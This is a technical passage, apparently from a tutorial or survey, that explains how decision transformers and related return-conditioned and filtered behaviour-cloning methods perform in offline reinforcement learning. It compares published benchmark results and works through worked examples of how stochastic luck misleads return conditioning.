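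If the target return never occurred in the training data, the reweighting formula is undefined and the training loss has no terms for that target. The model's behaviour then depends on how the network generalises.

Suppose the players who earned 0, 5 and 10 from some state had pushed a lever to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. Given a target of 20, one network might continue the straight line and push to 0.5. Another might level off at 0.3, and a third might go back to the average push in the data. All three fit the data equally well, and the only way to find out which earns the most is to run them in the environment.

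Experiments have produced several of these outcomes. In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that the decision transformer is "sometimes capable of extrapolation". Their example was Seaquest, a submarine game, where they could successfully prompt the model with returns above the highest in the dataset. The improvement was only from poor play to slightly better play, as the model scored 2.5 on a scale where a professional human scores 100.

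In a 2022 experiment with a simulated point moving towards a goal, Brandfonbrener and colleagues set the target return higher than any episode from the starting state had earned. The higher target did not improve the actions of the decision transformer or of RvS, the simpler return-conditioned network of Emmons and colleagues. RvS reverted to the behaviour policy, and the decision transformer kept reproducing the recorded episodes from that state.

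*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested RvS on the Walker datasets with several fixed targets, up to twice the expert's return. The best target was 0.8 times the highest recorded return on medium data, and exactly the highest recorded return on medium-replay and medium-expert data. Capping the target near the recorded maximum is therefore a simple safeguard, but it also rules out any extrapolation that might have worked. The paper's own method, CWBC, instead protects against excessive targets by adding a penalty that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. With the expert's return as its target, CWBC matched or exceeded the best result of plain RvS on all three datasets.

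### Ranking actions with a value function

Yang and Zhang propose a different repair, called Q-Align DT. Their model learns a value function $Q$ alongside the policy and uses it to check whether a higher target leads to a better action. In each training window, the program adds a random amount $\delta$ to all the return tokens and compares the new predicted action $\hat a^{\delta}$ with the original one, $\hat a$. If $\delta$ is positive, $\hat a^{\delta}$ should have at least as high a value, and if $\delta$ is negative, at most as high a value. The loss is

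$$L=L_{\text{imitation}}+\lambda\sum \mathbb 1[\text{wrong order}]\;\big|Q(s,\hat a^{\delta})-Q(s,\hat a)\big| .$$

The second term is zero whenever the order is right, so it does not keep pushing actions towards higher values. When Yang and Zhang tried a version that kept pushing, the score on the medium Hopper dataset fell from 102.5 to 42.9.

How closely the achieved return followed the target was measured across the whole D4RL scale, with targets from the random policy's return to the expert's in steps of 100. The error is the root mean square gap between the two, in D4RL points. Averaged over nine locomotion datasets, it was 21.39 for the decision transformer, 18.58 for RADT and 9.01 for Q-Align DT. RADT had a lower error than Q-Align DT on two of the three Hopper datasets.

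On this scale, many targets are higher than any return in the weaker datasets. The HalfCheetah results show how much this matters. The two columns use different units, so only values in the same column can be compared.

| HalfCheetah data | Model | Error within the recorded range (Tanaka and colleagues) | Error from random to expert (Yang and Zhang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | Decision transformer | 7.2 | 30.9 |
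| Medium-replay | RADT | 1.8 | 50.2 |
| Medium | Decision transformer | 36.9 | 29.2 |
| Medium | RADT | 36.3 | 25.2 |

The errors in the right-hand column can be compared with those of two hypothetical policies. On medium data, the decision transformer scores roughly 43. A policy that scored 43 whatever the target would have an error of about 30, and one that tracked the target perfectly up to 43 and then stayed there would still have an error of about 25. The decision transformer's error of 29.2 is close to the first value, so its behaviour there hardly depended on the target. On medium-replay data, where it scores about 37, the corresponding values are 32 and 29. Its error of 30.9 lies between them, so it is little evidence of how well the model tracks targets within the range of the data, and it does not contradict the good match that Chen and colleagues saw in 2021.

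RADT's error of 50.2 is far worse than a constant policy would achieve, and an error that large requires the return to fall sharply for many of the higher targets. The same architecture was almost exact within the recorded range, so a network that depends more on the return token may also be less reliable when that token has an unfamiliar value. This is only a plausible reading, because the two figures come from separate training runs by different groups.

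Q-Align DT had an error of 12.4 on HalfCheetah's medium data. Its best score there was 65, and a model that matched every target up to 65 but could score no higher would have an error of about 12. Part of its advantage is thus that it can reach higher scores, and this depends on the value function. Without the ranking term, the model scored 42.8 on these data, about the same as a decision transformer. When Yang and Zhang stopped updating the value function after pretraining, the average error on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 28.0. The convolution layer they had added to the attention inputs also helped, since the error was 14.2 without it.

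In a further test of control, models trained only to run had to hold speeds between 0 and 3, guided only by the target return. Forty targets were tried for the slowest speed and 40 for the fastest, and the targets for the speeds in between were interpolated from the best of each. Over 200 steps, Q-Align DT lost 142 points for deviating from the requested speed and for energy use, while the decision transformer lost 765.

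A higher score does not necessarily mean better tracking of the target return. QT, another variant, trains the policy to raise the estimated value of its actions whatever the target is. Yang and Zhang report that it averages about 90 points on the nine running datasets, against 76 for the decision transformer, but that its tracking error is 34.2, against 21.4. A policy that maximised return would also score well and track the target poorly.

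Yang and Zhang prove that, for extremely high targets, Q-Align DT picks the highest-value action, as an idealised QT would. No recorded episode has such a return, so the imitation term disappears. That leaves the ranking term, which reaches zero only if no recorded action in that state has a higher value than the chosen one. The proof assumes that the data contain every action in every state and that the model fits them well. Under those conditions, raising the target turns imitation into maximisation, but the preference for better actions comes from a value function, which the original decision transformer does not have.

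### Three rules for setting the target

With the original model, the user has to choose the target return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a target that is too low can lead the model to imitate mediocre episodes, while one that is too high can fall outside the data. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, an essay on agents that imitate human behaviour, compares three rules for choosing the target. The rules can be illustrated with a record in which 60% of episodes earned 0, 30% earned 5 and 10% earned 10, assuming for now that the model can achieve any return in the record.

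The simplest rule is to pick a satisfactory target return, such as 5, and keep it. The essay likens a model used this way to a satisficer, an agent that settles for any result that is good enough. The comparison is imperfect because a satisficer would accept 10 just as readily, whereas a model conditioned on exactly 5 imitates only the episodes that earned 5.

Another rule is to set the target at a percentile of past returns, so that the target rises if the record improves. The essay says this implements a quantiliser, an agent that draws at random from the best share of what a base policy would do. A quantiliser for the top 20% would draw returns of 5 and 10 equally often here and average 7.5, whereas asking for the 80th percentile would give 5. To match the quantiliser exactly, the program has to draw a return from the top 20% and then condition on it.

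Under the third rule, the program draws the target at random, with each return's past frequency multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the return. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) uses a version of this rule for a single model that plays many games. As *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) points out, this replaces the human's choice with the model's own return predictions. At every timestep, the program draws a return $R$ with a log-probability proportional, up to a constant, to

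$$\log P_\theta(R\mid\text{history})+\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}},$$

and then draws an action conditioned on that return. Here $P_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the bounds on the return, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the preference. The paper describes the resulting targets as "high-but-plausible". If the network gives a return zero probability, no exponential factor can bring it back. With accurate predictions, this would avoid the problem of the player in the previous section who entered the last round needing an impossible 14 points.

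*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* compares this last rule to an optimiser and regards it as the most aggressive. Suppose one episode in a million had earned 40, and the factor is $e^{0.5R}$. The program would then set 40 as its target about 96% of the time, while a quantiliser for the top 20% would do so five times in a million. The essay favours the percentile rule for this reason. Human demonstrations reflect concerns that the reward may omit, such as not knocking over vases, and a very rare episode with a very high return may have exploited the omission.

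### Exponential weighting as penalised maximisation

The comparison with an optimiser has an exact form. Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of episode $\tau$ under past behaviour, $R(\tau)$ its return, and $b$ a positive number. Exponential weighting gives the distribution

$$q^*(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)\,e^{bR(\tau)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,e^{bR(\tau)} .$$

To see what it maximises, take any other distribution $q$ over the same episodes. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from past behaviour is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\log\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}$. Replacing $p(\tau)$ with $Z\,q^*(\tau)\,e^{-bR(\tau)}$ and rearranging gives

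$$\mathbb E_q[R]-\frac1b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\frac1b\log Z-\frac1b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$. The last divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q=q^*$. Exponential weighting therefore maximises the expected return minus $1/b$ times the divergence from past behaviour. Kumar and colleagues reached the same solution in 2019, with $1/\beta$ in place of $b$. A program can therefore sample from it in their two steps, first drawing a return and then imitating the episodes that earned it.

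For the record above and $b=0.5$, the calculation is as follows.

| Return | Past probability | $e^{0.5R}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 12.2 | 3.65 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 148.4 | 14.84 | 0.78 |

The mean return rises from 2.5 to about 8.7. The divergence is 1.41, so the penalty is 2 × 1.41, or about 2.8, and the objective is 5.9. Always earning 10 would give a higher mean but a penalty of 4.6, for an objective of 5.4. Repeating past behaviour has no penalty, so its objective is 2.5. As $b$ approaches zero, the solution approaches past behaviour, and as $b$ grows, it concentrates on the highest return in the record.

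All of this assumes that the agent can choose the outcome of an episode. The exponential factor also changes the probabilities of the environment's random outcomes, which no policy can do. In a single round of the game from the first section, a take always earns 4, and a draw earns 10 one time in five. With $b=0.5$, the factor for a take is $e^{2}$, or 7.4. For a draw it averages $0.2\,e^{5}+0.8$, or 30.5. If past players chose each move half the time, about 80% of episodes in the weighted distribution are draws, nearly all of them winning ones. A policy that copies those moves draws about 80% of the time but still wins only one draw in five, so it averages 2.4 points, less than the past players' average of 3.

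## Comparison with cloning the best episodes

A user who only wants high returns may not need a target return, because it may be enough to delete the low-return episodes and train an ordinary behaviour-cloning network on the rest. Chen and colleagues called this percentile behaviour cloning (some later papers call it filtered behaviour cloning) and used it to test whether the decision transformer does more than imitate a good subset of its data.

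### Deleting episodes instead of labelling them

The program ranks the recorded episodes by return, keeps the top X% of the timesteps and trains a network to imitate the actions in them. When X is 100, this is plain behaviour cloning, and as X approaches zero, only the best episode remains. Lowering X gives the network examples from higher-return episodes, but fewer of them.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues derived the policy that this method would learn from unlimited data. If $g_\rho$ is the return that separates the top fraction $\rho$ of episodes from the rest, the policy is

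$$\pi_\rho(a\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\cdot\frac{P_\beta(g\ge g_\rho\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\ge g_\rho\mid s)}.$$

This is the decision transformer's reweighting formula with "a return of at least $g_\rho$" in place of "a return of exactly the target". When all successful episodes have the same return and the cut-off keeps only those episodes, the two methods have the same ideal policy. In the earlier two-action example, 240 of 1,000 episodes earned 10. If the other 760 earned nothing, a clone of the top 24% chooses A 75% of the time and B 25%, as a decision transformer does with a target of 10. Cloning the top 50% adds 260 failed episodes, most of which began with A, and B's share drops to about 15%. Cloning the top 10% leaves the shares at 75% and 25% on average, but the network has only 100 of the 240 successes to learn from.

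Cloning the best episodes produces a single policy, so a user who wants a different level of performance has to choose another cut-off and train again. With a decision transformer, the user only changes the target return.

The cut-off also removes good moves when they belong to episodes with low returns. Suppose a player of the two-round game passes and then takes, for a return of 4. A cut-off of 8 removes both moves, even though the take was good. The decision transformer still trains on that take, and labels it with a return-to-go of 4, the same as the second take in an episode with two takes.

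A single cut-off can also fail when some episodes start from harder positions. If half the episodes start in an easy room and earn 5 or 10, and half start in a hard room and earn 0 or 4, the top half comes entirely from the easy room, so the clone gets no training data from the hard one. With a decision transformer, the user can set a target of 10 in the easy room and 4 in the hard room, but must know which returns are realistic in each.

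Chen and colleagues point out that finding the best cut-off requires running the resulting policies in the environment, which an offline learner cannot do. They therefore treat percentile cloning as a diagnostic tool rather than a realistic method. But the decision transformer has a similar problem with its target return. For HalfCheetah, Chen and colleagues used half the expert's return because they found it worked better. In Atari, they set the target at about the highest recorded return for Breakout and Pong, and at about five times the highest recorded return for Qbert and Seaquest. Emmons and colleagues also tuned the target for every task, and list choosing it without access to the environment as an open problem.

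### Coverage and the amount of data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared worst-case guarantees for the two methods. They considered episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, in a world where each step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\alpha_f$ be the smallest share of episodes, from any starting state, that earned the target return, and let $\alpha_\rho$ be the corresponding share that passed the cut-off. With unlimited data, the average return falls short of the target by at most

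$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+2\Big)H^2 .$$

For percentile cloning, the shortfall from the cut-off $g_\rho$ has the same bound with $\alpha_\rho$ in place of $\alpha_f$. Both bounds are zero in a deterministic environment, as long as some episodes qualify from every starting state. In a stochastic environment, both grow as qualifying episodes become rarer.

The methods differ more when data are limited. Given $N$ episodes, return conditioning trains on all of them, while percentile cloning trains on only $\rho N$. In both error bounds, the term due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training episodes. Keeping a tenth of the episodes therefore multiplies this term for cloning by $10^{1/4}$, or about 1.8.

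That seems to favour return conditioning, but its bound multiplies the same error by a further $1/\alpha_f$, which the bound for cloning does not include. If one episode in ten earned the target, this factor is 10. The factor appears because the training loss averages over all recorded returns, so the loss can be low even when the error is large at the one return the user asks for. These are upper bounds and may be loose, so they do not show which method learns more from a given dataset.

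The decision transformer may have an advantage because it can generalise across returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect return conditioning to do better than cloning if the low-return episodes still contain useful information about how to act in the environment. They note that for cloning to match the best possible policy can require a cut-off so strict that the share of episodes kept shrinks exponentially with episode length. However, a return-conditioned network has to represent behaviour for many returns instead of one, which may require a larger model and cancel part of the benefit.

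### The 2021 experiments

Chen and colleagues trained clones on the top 10%, 25%, 40% and 100% of the data. Their first comparison used eight datasets: the medium and medium-replay versions of the three running tasks and of Reacher, a goal-reaching task that is not part of D4RL. They left out the medium-expert data. The decision transformer's average score was 56.1, and the 10% clone's was 56.7. The 25% and 40% clones averaged 52.7 and 49.4, and the clone trained on all the data averaged 39.5.

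The eight individual scores listed for the decision transformer actually average 54.9, so one of the printed numbers must be wrong. On the six running datasets alone, the averages are 61.7 for the decision transformer and 61.6 for the 10% clone. Each decision transformer score is the mean of three training runs with different random seeds, and the spread ranges from 0.1 to 7.0 points. The paper gives no spread for the clones. These results can show that the methods perform similarly, but not which one is better.

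The averages also obscure large differences on individual datasets, where sometimes the decision transformer was ahead and sometimes the 10% clone was. On Hopper with medium-replay data, the decision transformer scored 82.7 and the clone 70.6, while on Reacher with medium-replay data, the decision transformer scored 18.0 and the clone 33.1. The choice of cut-off matters most where the episodes vary in quality. It made almost no difference on HalfCheetah's medium data, where every clone scored about 43, but on Hopper's medium-replay data the score fell from 70.6 when cloning the top 10% of episodes to 27.6 when cloning all of them.

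On the Hopper datasets, Chen and colleagues also moved all of each episode's reward to its last step. This leaves the return unchanged, so percentile cloning keeps the same episodes and learns the same policy. The decision transformer averaged 82.2 over three datasets and percentile cloning averaged 79.7, while conservative Q-learning scored below 10 on all of them. The decision transformer is therefore not the only method that tolerates delayed rewards.

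The decision transformer scored much higher than the clones on the 1% Atari datasets. The scores are again means over three seeds, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Game | Decision transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 28.5 ± 8.2 | 73.5 ± 6.4 | 108.2 ± 67.5 | 138.9 ± 61.7 |
| Qbert | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 6.6 ± 1.7 | 16.0 ± 13.8 | 11.8 ± 5.8 | 17.3 ± 14.7 |
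| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 13.3 ± 2.7 | 72.7 ± 13.3 | 85.2 ± 20.0 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 1.6 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

In all four games, the best clone was the one trained on all the data. The Atari clones used the same network and settings as the decision transformer, so the comparison with full cloning isolates the effect of the return tokens. In Breakout, the return tokens nearly doubled the average score, but with only three seeds and wide spreads, the gap is slightly less than two standard errors, if the spreads are standard deviations. In Qbert, full cloning scored slightly higher than the decision transformer, by much less than the spread.

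Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the amount of data, which they describe as plentiful in D4RL and scarce in Atari. But the number of timesteps cannot be the whole explanation, because cloning worked well on a tenth of a medium-replay dataset, which by their figures is at most 40,000 steps, fewer than the 50,000 in a tenth of the Atari data. A likely reason for the contrast is that Atari states are images, so the network must also learn to recognise what is on the screen, whereas states in the running tasks are short lists of numbers.

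The last comparison used Key-to-Door, a grid game with three rooms. The first contains a key, the second is empty and the third contains a door. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door, but only if it picked up the key. The data came from random play. Percentile cloning meant training only on the successful episodes.

| Recorded episodes | Decision transformer | Successful episodes only | Full cloning | Conservative Q-learning | Random play |
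|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.8% | 69.9% | 1.4% | 13.1% | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% | 3.1% |

If the recorded episodes succeeded as often as random play did in the test, the clone learned from about 31 episodes in the smaller dataset and 310 in the larger. The decision transformer, which also trained on all the failures, scored 1.9 points higher than the clone with the smaller dataset and 0.5 points lower with the larger. Chen and colleagues report neither the number of seeds nor the spread, so these differences may be noise. Both methods succeeded far more often than the recorded episodes did because they favour the successful choice at every step, as in the earlier example with a second move.

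### A network without attention or history

The decision transformer differs from the D4RL clones in using return tokens and a transformer. The clones were simple feed-forward networks, which Chen and colleagues had found to work better than transformers for cloning. In 2021, Emmons and colleagues separated the two differences by giving a return to a feed-forward network. Their RvS model has two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Its input is the current state and the average reward per step from that state onward, without any history.

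They compared it with the decision transformer and a clone of the top 10% on twelve running datasets, three in each row below.

| Data | Top-10% clone | Decision transformer | RvS | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| Medium-replay | 59.7 | 62.0 | 57.4 | 77.1 |
| Medium | 58.1 | 61.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| Medium-expert | 104.3 | 100.8 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
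| Average | 56.2 | 57.0 | 54.7 | 63.0 |

The three imitation methods' average scores are within 2.3 points of one another. RvS used five seeds, but most of the decision transformer's scores come from the 2021 paper, so the methods did not run under identical conditions. The transformer adds little on these tasks, but that does not carry over to Atari. Emmons and colleagues did not test Atari, and a one-step context had greatly lowered the decision transformer's scores in three of the four games there.

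Performance depended on network size and on dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting. Dropout helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Error on held-out data did not reliably predict which settings would achieve the highest return, so tuning an imitation method also requires trial runs in the environment.

Emmons and colleagues also varied the target return on Walker's medium-expert data, which contains two kinds of episode. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The network could switch between the two behaviours but could not produce anything in between. They conclude that RvS is in effect "mimicking a subset of the demonstrations", without a program to filter them. Percentile cloning produces the same behaviour by deleting episodes.

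### Larger comparisons in 2023 and 2025

*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared the decision transformer with conservative Q-learning and behaviour cloning, using five seeds for each result. On nine running datasets with the original rewards, the decision transformer averaged 77.5 and Q-learning 83.6. When the researchers moved all the reward to the last step, the decision transformer still averaged 76.6, while Q-learning fell to 40.8. Full cloning averaged 38.7 in both cases. On two robot-arm tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, with data from a partly trained agent, the decision transformer had a success rate of 88%, against 57% for full cloning and 30% for Q-learning with the reward at the end.

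The ranking changed on data collected by people controlling the robot arm. Full cloning beat the decision transformer on all eight of these datasets, for example by 91.3% to 83.1% on demonstrations by a single skilled operator. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that these demonstrations are good enough to copy directly but too few to train a sequence model well.

Another experiment trained each method on the best X% of the running data, ranked by return, for a range of X. Cloning did best with the top 20–40% and got worse as more episodes were added. The decision transformer needed about the top 20% to reach its highest score, and adding worse episodes never lowered it. The return label evidently keeps bad episodes from harming the model, but on these tasks the lower 80% of the data did not noticeably improve it either.

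Their main comparison used only cloning of all episodes. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the tests with the reward given at the end of each episode and added a policy cloned from the top 10% of episodes. They used the same cut-off for every running dataset, so the policy's success did not depend on tuning the percentage for each one. They also trained a decision transformer on the same 10%, and again used five seeds.

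| | Decision transformer, all data | Top-10% clone | Decision transformer, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 63.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Medium-replay | 58.8 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| Medium-expert | 104.3 | 104.6 | 98.0 |
| Average | 75.4 | 78.2 | 72.9 |

The clone had the higher mean on seven of the nine datasets. Most of its lead comes from Hopper's medium-replay data, where it scored 93.5 against 71.6. On the other eight datasets, its average lead is less than half a point, and the spreads on Hopper and Walker are often 10 points or more. On the two Robomimic tasks, where the filter kept all successful episodes, the clone succeeded in 89% of attempts and the decision transformer in 86%. These figures come from the best evaluation during training, so they are somewhat optimistic. The clone's network had about half as many parameters as the decision transformer and took about a third of the time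 to train.

On Hopper's medium-replay data, the decision transformer beat the 10% clone by 12 points in 2021. The clone scored 70.6 on this dataset in Chen and colleagues' experiments, 75.9 in Emmons and colleagues' and 93.5 in Omori and colleagues'. This range is wider than the usual gap between the methods, so differences in implementation can decide which method wins on a single dataset.

Omori and colleagues argue that when an episode can only succeed or fail, the return token just marks which episodes are good, so the decision transformer should behave much like a filtered clone. The formula for $\pi_\rho$ supports this, since "at least 1" and "exactly 1" then describe the same episodes. They conclude that there is little reason to prefer the decision transformer on robot tasks that supply the state as numbers. For tasks with ordinary rewards, they base this conclusion on earlier papers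 rather than new experiments.

### What the low-return episodes contribute

The Atari clones are the clearest case of low-return episodes helping. Adding the other 90% of the data raised their Breakout score from 28.5 to 138.9, although they never received a return as input. The network must have learned something from the extra episodes other than which behaviour earns more, perhaps how to read the screen or how the controls work.

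A filter can also delete good examples. In one of the D4RL kitchen datasets, human operators complete every task in every episode. Cloning all the episodes scored 65.0 there, and Emmons and colleagues' 10% filter reduced the score to 4.0. In another kitchen dataset, only some episodes contain the desired tasks in sequence, and the same filter raised the score from 38.0 to 66.0.

Omori and colleagues tested how low-return episodes affect the decision transformer by training a filtered version without them. Removing these episodes lowered the average score on the running tasks by 2.5 points but raised the success rate on the robot-arm tasks from 86% to 91%. Given the spread of the results, neither change is strong evidence. Low-return episodes seem to matter most when there are too few of the best episodes for the network to learn the task's basic skills. They add little when the best tenth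 or fifth of episodes is enough to learn those skills, as in the running tasks and Key-to-Door.

Even a clear win over percentile cloning would not be evidence that the decision transformer maximises return. In Breakout, much of its lead over the 10% clone disappears once the clone can learn from all the data. The remaining lead comes from the return tokens, which let the model learn from every episode and still imitate the good ones. A percentile clone would imitate them just as well if it had enough of them, so the decision transformer's advantage is better generalisation from limited data.

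Data without good episodes provide a more direct test, because the learner has to find better behaviour than any it can copy. On HalfCheetah data from a random policy, the 10% clone scored 2.0, the decision transformer 2.2 and RvS 3.9, while conservative Q-learning reached 18.6. Q-learning's advantage was much smaller on the random data for Hopper and Walker, so it does not succeed reliably either. But return conditioning did not produce a policy much better than random play in any of the three cases.

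## When a high return was due to luck

In the earlier two-action example, the model copied the actions of successful episodes but could not copy their luck. Conditioning on a return does not separate the two. Let $h_t$ stand for everything that happened in an episode up to the action at step $t$, including the current state. Among recorded episodes with the same starting state and return $g$, the probability of a particular episode $\tau$ is

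$$P_\beta(\tau\mid s_1,g)=\prod_t P_\beta(a_t\mid h_t,g)\;P_\beta(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,g).$$

A perfectly trained decision transformer learns the left-hand factor, which gives the actions. When it acts, the environment supplies the rewards and next states with probabilities that do not depend on $g$. If those probabilities did depend on $g$ in the selected episodes, the model copies actions from episodes with luckier outcomes than it can expect when it acts.

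Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give an extreme example. One action returns 100 with a probability of 1%, while another always returns 10. With a target of 100, the model always chooses the first action and earns 1 on average. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that no policy could win every gamble in the real environment, so it makes no sense to treat the winning episodes as expert demonstrations.

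### A guarantee for nearly deterministic worlds

The worst-case bound in the comparison with percentile cloning is Theorem 1 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. It applies to perfectly trained models and episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and it rests on three assumptions:

1. Return coverage: from every starting state, at least a share $\alpha_f$ of the recorded episodes earned exactly the target return $f(s_1)$.
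2. Near determinism: each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and anything else happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The starting state may be random.
3. Consistent target: $f(s)=f(s')+r$, so the target falls by each reward received, as it does when a decision transformer runs.

Under these assumptions, the model's average return falls short of the target by at most $\varepsilon(1/\alpha_f+2)H^2$.

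The term with $1/\alpha_f$ comes from lucky episodes in the data. Suppose one episode in 20 earned the target and chance interferes with 1% of the actions at any given step. In the worst case, all the episodes affected at that step earned the target, and they make up 0.01/0.05, or 20%, of those that did. This can happen at each of the $H$ steps, and copying the wrong actions can reduce the return by up to $H$ points. The remaining $2\varepsilon H^2$ covers chance events while the policy is acting.

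The bound is informative only for short episodes or very small $\varepsilon$. With ten steps, $\alpha_f=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. With 100 steps, the bound is 120 points, which is more than the highest possible return.

In a deterministic world the bound is zero, so the model achieves any target return that the data cover, whether high or low. This guarantees matching, as defined in the opening section. The paper's Corollary 2 shows that the model also maximises return if the user sets the target to the best achievable return from each starting state and the data contain that return.

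Corollary 1 extends this to nearly deterministic worlds. There is a target for which the model's expected return is at most $\varepsilon(1/\alpha_f+3)H^2$ below that of the best policy. This target is the return the best policy would earn if every action had its usual result, so the user has to know it in advance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that dynamic programming needs neither this knowledge nor a nearly deterministic world, although it has its own coverage requirements.

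### Two games in which the model picks badly

One-step games show that the factor $1/\alpha_f$ is real, not an artefact of the proof. In both games below, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

In the first game, a safe action always pays 0.9, and a gamble has a 10% chance of paying 1 and otherwise pays nothing. The players in the data chose each action half the time. Out of 1,000 episodes, 50 earned a return of 1, and all 50 were gambles. A model given a target return of 1 therefore always gambles and averages 0.1. Always choosing the safe action would have earned 0.9, and the players in the data averaged 0.5.

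This is consistent with the earlier result that exact conditioning never makes success less likely. The model earns a return of exactly 1 in 10% of episodes, compared with 5% for the players. It does worse on average because a return of 0.9 does not count as success when the target is 1. Lowering the target to 0.9 solves the problem, but a user who sets the target to the highest return in the data would not do this.

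In the other game, changing the target does not help. The good action gives a reward of 1 with 90% probability and the bad action with 10% probability, but the players chose the good action only 10% of the time and the bad action the other 90%.

| | Recorded episodes | Return of 1 | Return of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Bad action | 900 | 90 | 810 |

With a target of 1, the model imitates 90 episodes of each kind, so it chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. With a target of 0, the only other return in the data, it chooses the good action in 10 of 820 cases and averages 0.11. The players averaged 0.18, so a target of 1 improves on their play, but always choosing the good action would average 0.9. As in the earlier two-action example, the bad action was chosen often enough to offset its low success rate.

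Making the game more predictable does not help if the good action becomes rarer at the same rate. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the good action pays off 99% of the time and the players choose it 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 episodes, each action produces 99 successes, so the model still chooses each action half the time. Its expected return is now 0.49 below the best policy's, compared with 0.4 before. Coverage dropped from 18% to about 2%, so the ratio $\varepsilon/\alpha_f$ stayed near one half.

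The data are enough to identify the better action. In the table, the good action averaged 0.9 over 100 trials, and the bad action averaged 0.1 over 900. A method that compares these averages would choose the good action, but the imitation loss does not compute them.

### When the data come from several aims

Luck causes a further problem when the data come from a model that was given different targets. In 2022, Eysenbach and colleagues studied a setting in which a user asks a model for various outcomes, labels each episode with the outcome it actually produced, and trains the next model on all the episodes together.

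Suppose action A produces outcome X 70% of the time and outcome Y the other 30%. Action B produces Y 40% of the time and otherwise nothing useful. The user asks for X and Y equally often. The current model chooses A when asked for X and B when asked for Y, which is the best possible policy.

In 1,000 episodes, the model chooses actions A and B 500 times each. The return Y follows A 150 times, by luck, and follows B 200 times. When a new model trained on these episodes is asked for Y, it chooses A 43% of the time (150 of 350 cases) and B 57% of the time. It produces Y 35.7% of the time, compared with 40% for the old model. Another round of the same procedure lowers the rate to 33.5%.

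Eysenbach and colleagues explain this by splitting the training into two steps. An averaging step merges the policies for all outcomes into one, which here plays A and B equally often and produces Y 35% of the time. An improvement step then reweights the merged policy by how often each action led to Y, which raises the rate to 35.7%. The improvement step never lowers the rate, but it can regain less than the averaging step loses. In their own example, with two tasks and a continuous range of actions, the new policies earned about 13% less than the old ones. The calculations assume perfect training on unlimited data, so a larger network or dataset would not prevent the loss.

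The size of the loss depends on the tasks. If the tasks call for similar actions, merging their data can help by reducing noise, and if they visit different states, there is nothing to merge. If the user asks for only one outcome while collecting data, there is no averaging step. An offline dataset can also mix the play of people with different aims, although a decision transformer can partly identify the player from the episode's history.

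Their correction is to train an additional clone $C(a\mid s)$ that does not receive the outcome as input. The new policy for outcome $e$ is then

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s,e)\propto\beta(a\mid s,e)\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s,e)}{C(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the usual outcome-conditioned model and $\beta(a\mid s,e)$ is the old policy for the same outcome. For outcome Y, the ratio is 0.43/0.5 for A and 0.57/0.5 for B. These numbers are in the proportion three to four, the same as the success rates of 30% and 40%. The ratio therefore does the work of a value function, although both of its parts come from cloning. Multiplying it by the old policy, which always chose B, leaves B at 100%.

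The proof that this procedure approaches the best policy also requires a filter. An episode recorded for one outcome can be used as an example of another only if the policies for the two outcomes would have produced it with nearly the same probability. Eysenbach and colleagues found this filter unnecessary in practice and left it out of their main experiments.

On a published set of goal-reaching tasks, the correction produced a median improvement of only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when the researchers skewed the distribution of actions in these tasks, and 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals. They suggest that the original tasks may be accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform. The correction undoes the merging of policies, but it does not turn a single conditioning step into maximisation. In the game with the popular bad action, there was only one old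 policy, so the corrected formula gives the same even split as before.

### Labelling episodes with an average return

Paster and colleagues kept return conditioning but changed the label. They proved that a model can reliably achieve a label $z$ only if, in the recorded data, knowing $z$ does not change the probabilities of what the environment does next:

$$P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t,z)=P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t).$$

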